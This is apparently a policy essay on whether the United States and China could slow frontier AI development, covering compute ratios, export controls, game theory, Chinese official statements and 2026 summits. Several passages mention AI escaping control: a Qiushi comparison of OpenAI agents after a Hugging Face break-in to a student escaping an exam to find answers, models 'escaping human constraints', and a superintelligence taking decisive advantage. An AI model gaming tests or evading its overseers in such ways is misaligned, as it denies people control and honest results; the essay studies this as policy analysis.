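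A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this route by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months. These are forecasts about a rule only weeks old, but if Moonshot's is even roughly right, losing foreign chips would delay the lab far more than a first model filing, which takes a few months.

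A model's capability depends on methods as well as compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 in 2023. Kimi K2 Thinking still scored 145 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, because better methods more than made up for using less computation. If compute alone mattered, labs with a tenth of the spending would probably be more than half a year behind.

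### How much speed the United States could give up

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. The edge of a leading American lab over its Chinese counterpart is smaller, about 3.5 times. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack suggests that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed when both labs have equally capable models. That is close to the square root of 3.5, and the rule gives these figures if the Chinese lab devotes all its compute to research:

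| Share of the American lab's compute spent on research | Compute relative to the Chinese lab | Research speed relative to the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | Equal | Equal |

So the American lab could match its rival's pace with 29 per cent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. The square root is a rough guess, but it doesn't affect the 29 per cent, which is simply one divided by 3.5. That figure does assume that both labs get the same use out of a chip. If Chinese engineers did twice as much with each one, the American lab would need 57 per cent of its compute to keep up.

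China could also pool all its compute in a single national project. That project would still have less compute than the leading American lab if the lab controlled more than a ninth of American compute. If the lab's share were smaller, the Chinese project would have more, unless American companies pooled their compute too, which competition law and rivalry might prevent.

The ratio would shrink if export controls failed. If Chinese labs doubled their compute through smuggling and foreign data centres, the edge per lab would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and matching their pace would again take 57 per cent of an American lab's compute. Some chips are certainly getting through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China illegally through Malaysia. Under Parrack's assumptions, American labs could slow down without losing their lead only while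 the controls hold reasonably well.

### Distillation and theft

A compute advantage does not protect a lab whose rival can take its results. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy research secrets. He cites a 2024 RAND study for the view that frontier labs are not on track to withstand attacks by a determined state. He wants the labs to use the time gained by pacing to improve their security.

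A stolen model would erase the lead immediately, whether or not American labs had slowed down. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that slowing American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

Whether Chinese labs could overtake a slower leader depends on where their capability comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, distinguish capability built on domestic chips, talent and data from capability obtained from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If all Chinese progress came from copying, Chinese labs could catch up with a slower leader but never pass it. If none did, they would keep their present speed and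 could overtake. The true share is somewhere in between, and it can't be determined by measuring today's lag.

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made a related argument in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs in June 2023. They doubted that American regulation would let China surge ahead, partly because Chinese labs relied heavily on foreign research and faced chip controls and domestic censorship. Three and a half years later, China has not taken the lead. Their scepticism about Chinese labs looks less sound now that those labs are only months behind, but dependence on foreign research could help explain both why the labs are close and why they have not taken the lead.

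### Invention and diffusion

Ding also questions whether being first with the best model matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain power chiefly through diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, rather than by inventing it. In the late nineteenth century Germany excelled in the chemical industry, but the United States rose faster because it trained many engineers who spread machine-based manufacturing across its industries.

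On this view, a few months' lead at the frontier matters less than how many hospitals, factories and offices use AI well. Chinese rules may then matter more than the frontier comparisons suggest, because waiting for approval delays public use even when it doesn't slow research. Cheap open-weight models, however, make adoption easier. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks.

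Diffusion also takes compute, because every running copy of a model needs chips. Parrack calculates that if China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for putting AI to work. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, spending half a unit each leaves them with 0.5 and 8.5. But diffusion in Ding's sense takes more than chips, because companies also need people who know what to do with the models.

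His historical cases unfolded over decades. Amodei fears systems that could speed up their own development within months. If he is right, even a short lead might matter before the technology spread widely.

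## What Chinese documents and interviews show about slowing down

The CAC's rules place few limits on AI development, so they can't show whether Beijing would ever agree to slow it. The race argument assumes it wouldn't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) notes that people in the AI industry often defend American strategy on this basis just after admitting they aren't experts on China. He asked a dozen China experts whether Beijing would agree to slow down.

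### Two possible games

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and pacing, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Their rankings could take either of two forms:

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other paces | 4 | 3 |
| Both pace | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It paces and the other races | 1 | 1 |

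In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other country slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if it races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. A Chinese promise to slow down wouldn't help, because the United States would do better by racing even if it believed the promise. The two countries would need an agreement with inspections and penalties to make racing alone less attractive.

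In the assurance game, each country does best by matching the other. Pacing outranks racing by 4 to 3 if the other country paces, but racing outranks pacing by 2 to 1 if the other country races. Each country would therefore slow down if it were confident enough that the other would. If the ranks are treated as amounts of value and p is the probability that the other country paces, pacing is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so pacing is better when p is above one half. If being the only one to slow down were a disaster worth −8 instead of 1, p would have to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

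A Chinese government that would prefer both countries to slow down will still race as long as it expects the Americans to. The speed of Chinese labs is therefore weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept a mutual slowdown, and better evidence has to come from what Chinese officials, companies and experts write, promise and say in interviews.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The rankings depend largely on what the winner would get. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead that would allow "complete world domination". An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes two ways AI might provide one. A superintelligent system could cripple an enemy's command-and-control systems through cyberattacks, or it could keep improving itself until no other country could catch up scientifically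 with its owner. The essay's author doubts both. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* lists the possibility of such an advantage among the race argument's hidden premises.

If the premise is true and the winner can control its AI, the best outcome for a country is to race while its rival paces itself, and the reverse is a catastrophe. Countries can usually escape a prisoner's dilemma by dealing with each other year after year, because each can punish the other for cheating, but a country that has lost permanently can't punish anyone. If the first superintelligence would probably escape its builders' control, however, a government might prefer mutual pacing to winning.

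Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. As Sheehan summarizes it, Bessent fears that China could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States in permanent subservience. Sheehan says that people who work on nuclear security have a very hard time accepting this. His two positions are compatible, because a country may want to be the only one racing even for an ordinary military or economic advantage. But a country can recover from an ordinary disadvantage, which leaves more room for repeated bargaining and makes a modest slowdown less risky.

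China's leaders may not believe in the decisive advantage either. Sheehan says Xi Jinping sees AI as something that improves many industries, and that the government's biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", aims to add AI to fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. He says Americans tend to judge each new development by whether it is a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across fields. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has less reason either to race for it or to give anything up to prevent it.

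### What official texts say about losing control

Chinese authorities have at least acknowledged AI's dangers in writing. TC260, a national standards committee, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. The framework covers the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control, and the 2025 version adds "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also cites the national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months after that plan, Xi told the Politburo that China should build systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

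Little of this binds the labs. The framework is only guidance. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators start requiring tests for catastrophic risk.

The language became stronger in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, Zhong Yan (2026), writing on the website of the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, compared OpenAI's agents to a student who escapes from an exam room to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong treated loss of control as a real risk and urged leading companies to develop AI with caution. But he insisted that governance should speed up and that refusing to develop or use AI was never the right response. He criticised Europe for regulating so strictly that it hampers innovation and the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

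On 16 November, Qing Yuan (2026) warned in *Qiushi* that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers take the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and some read the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

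The article calls for red lines that nobody may cross and reasonable room for companies to experiment, but not for a slowdown. On international cooperation, it recommends starting with easy subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because mistrust between the great powers has made military AI and joint risk assessment hard to discuss. Under that approach, talks on the pace of AI development would come very late.

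Some of Beijing's advisers reject slowing down outright. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that hinder AI because of "one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Other prominent scientists sound more worried. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there in July that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humanity and causing its extinction (Guancha, 2026, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*). He spoke of a responsibility to control AI, which need not mean developing it more slowly.

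The official texts partly support the race argument's premise. In them, Beijing takes the danger seriously but does not propose to slow down. They don't show what it would do if the Americans slowed down.

### How China received Amodei's plan

Amodei's essay of 12 September was a closer test of that, though still a poor one. Within days, a foreign ministry spokesperson called it "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Many Americans concluded that China had rejected the idea of pacing. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) argue that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei had described China and hardly dealt with pacing.

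In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered some of this, but the Chinese government made no statements about it. Amodei's later essay combined the same proposal with a warning about the Chinese Communist Party and a call for tighter export controls. This fits the view that Beijing was responding to the warning and the call for controls rather than to the proposed slowdown, though the essay also got more attention everywhere, which may partly explain the response.

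The plan also wasn't an offer of mutual pacing as the game describes it, because Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back first and use the resulting lead to build a global safety regime. A government could prefer mutual pacing to every other outcome and still refuse to start from a position its rival had deliberately weakened, so we can't infer from the refusal which game China is playing.

State media have even made an argument that fits the assurance game. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a *Global Times* article, argued that the shared risks of AI would remain even if someone won the race. Two days later, the newspaper published a less conciliatory article. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who said that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't both aimed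 to contain China. If officials share that suspicion, an American promise to pace would do little to raise their estimate of p.

Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection. Many Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. Both objections are also common in the United States. In private conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response.

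Those conversations are the best evidence against the idea that China would never slow down, but Sheehan and Zhuang do not name the participants, and people who talk to American researchers may be unusually open to cooperation. They may also have less influence than Gao, who said the opposite in public. Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

### What the companies have promised and done

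In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess their models before release, keep testing them afterwards and attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five companies that had not signed the original signed this version.

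Some labs elsewhere have made more specific promises in what they call frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer announces which dangerous capabilities it will test for, which results it would consider alarming and how it would respond. Zhang and colleagues want China to make these policies compulsory for frontier developers. They argue that China's emergency law already divides disaster management into four phases, and that setting thresholds and testing against them would fit the first two, prevention and monitoring.

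The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, offers a Chinese template for such a policy. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. In biology, for example, a model crosses a red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, which developers are meant to check by testing its biological knowledge and laboratory skills. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and get more oversight before continuing. If the model reaches a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or withhold the model from the public.

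This is a form of pacing that depends on test results. A lab has to slow down only if it reaches a red line, and it may then have to stop regardless of what its competitors are doing. The Chinese framework is detailed but voluntary, and it doesn't show that any company would give up a launch to follow it.

DeepSeek has also reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. In November 2025 CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. Regulators could one day use tests like these to decide when to step in, but unpublished results give Washington no reason for confidence.

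Meanwhile, the labs' ambitions are growing. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier on this. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal, and other labs have discussed recursive self-improvement on earnings calls. A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who suspects that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

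Chorzempa adds that the labs see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and hope to build on the solutions. If so, the labs are unlikely to slow down voluntarily, and any restraint would have to come from the government. American safety research could then also protect people from Chinese models, if the Americans share it.

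In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge gradually from robots and contact with the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine software rapidly improving itself. China has a strong robotics industry and too few advanced chips, so each side may be predicting the future that suits its own strengths. People who expect progress to come from robots might think they would lose little by accepting a limit on recursive self-improvement, but they might also see little need for one.

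### The case for disbelief

A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still not be persuaded. Warnings about extinction are easy to publish, and as far as the published record shows, neither the framework nor the company commitments have forced a lab to delay a model because of catastrophic risk. The warnings also serve other purposes. The *Qiushi* article that mentions human survival goes on to attack export controls and promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026.

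The binding rules fit the same interpretation, since the Party wrote them mainly to protect itself. Sheehan, who thinks Americans can learn from these rules, agrees that the early ones were meant to stop AI from disrupting the state's control of information. Safety from runaway AI is a newer concern, and nobody has yet seen it take priority over economic growth.

This is a strong reason not to treat Chinese statements as promises. It is a weaker guide to what Beijing will do, because a government that regulates to protect itself may come to see uncontrollable AI as a threat. Beijing slowed approvals of self-driving systems after a fatal crash, so it will delay a favoured technology when the danger is visible at home. But the first visible danger from frontier AI might be very large.

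### The summits and safety in parallel

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, their governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. At the second, in Washington in September, they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a session of the dialogue for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Xi said humans must keep AI under control. Before the talks, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

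They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's published record of the meeting adds little detail. The same day, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An incident channel is worth having because it could keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, but none of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

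The lack of a pacing agreement is hard to blame on China alone. The United States has not offered one, and its president has publicly promised to stay ahead. It is not known whether Beijing would accept a reciprocal offer.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. They would use the official dialogue and unofficial meetings of experts to warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

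Some safety methods also make models more capable, so Sheehan would share only those that improve safety much more than capability. He would give even an adversary a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He would not loosen export controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that adopts such measures only as a concession will carry them out badly. If Chinese officials were interested only in that exchange, he would end the talks.

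The approach doesn't require trust. American officials couldn't simply believe a Chinese colleague who claimed to take a risk seriously, but a few hours of technical questions might reveal whether anyone had thought about it. In an assurance game, that knowledge could raise each side's estimate of p, making pacing more likely later. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would have selfish reasons to test their models, since a system that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou would be a problem for China first.

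Those selfish reasons apply less easily to pacing. A test may delay a lab by a few weeks, but a country could lose its position during a long slowdown, and few governments would accept that without knowing what their rival was doing. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that both countries would then have to adapt quickly.
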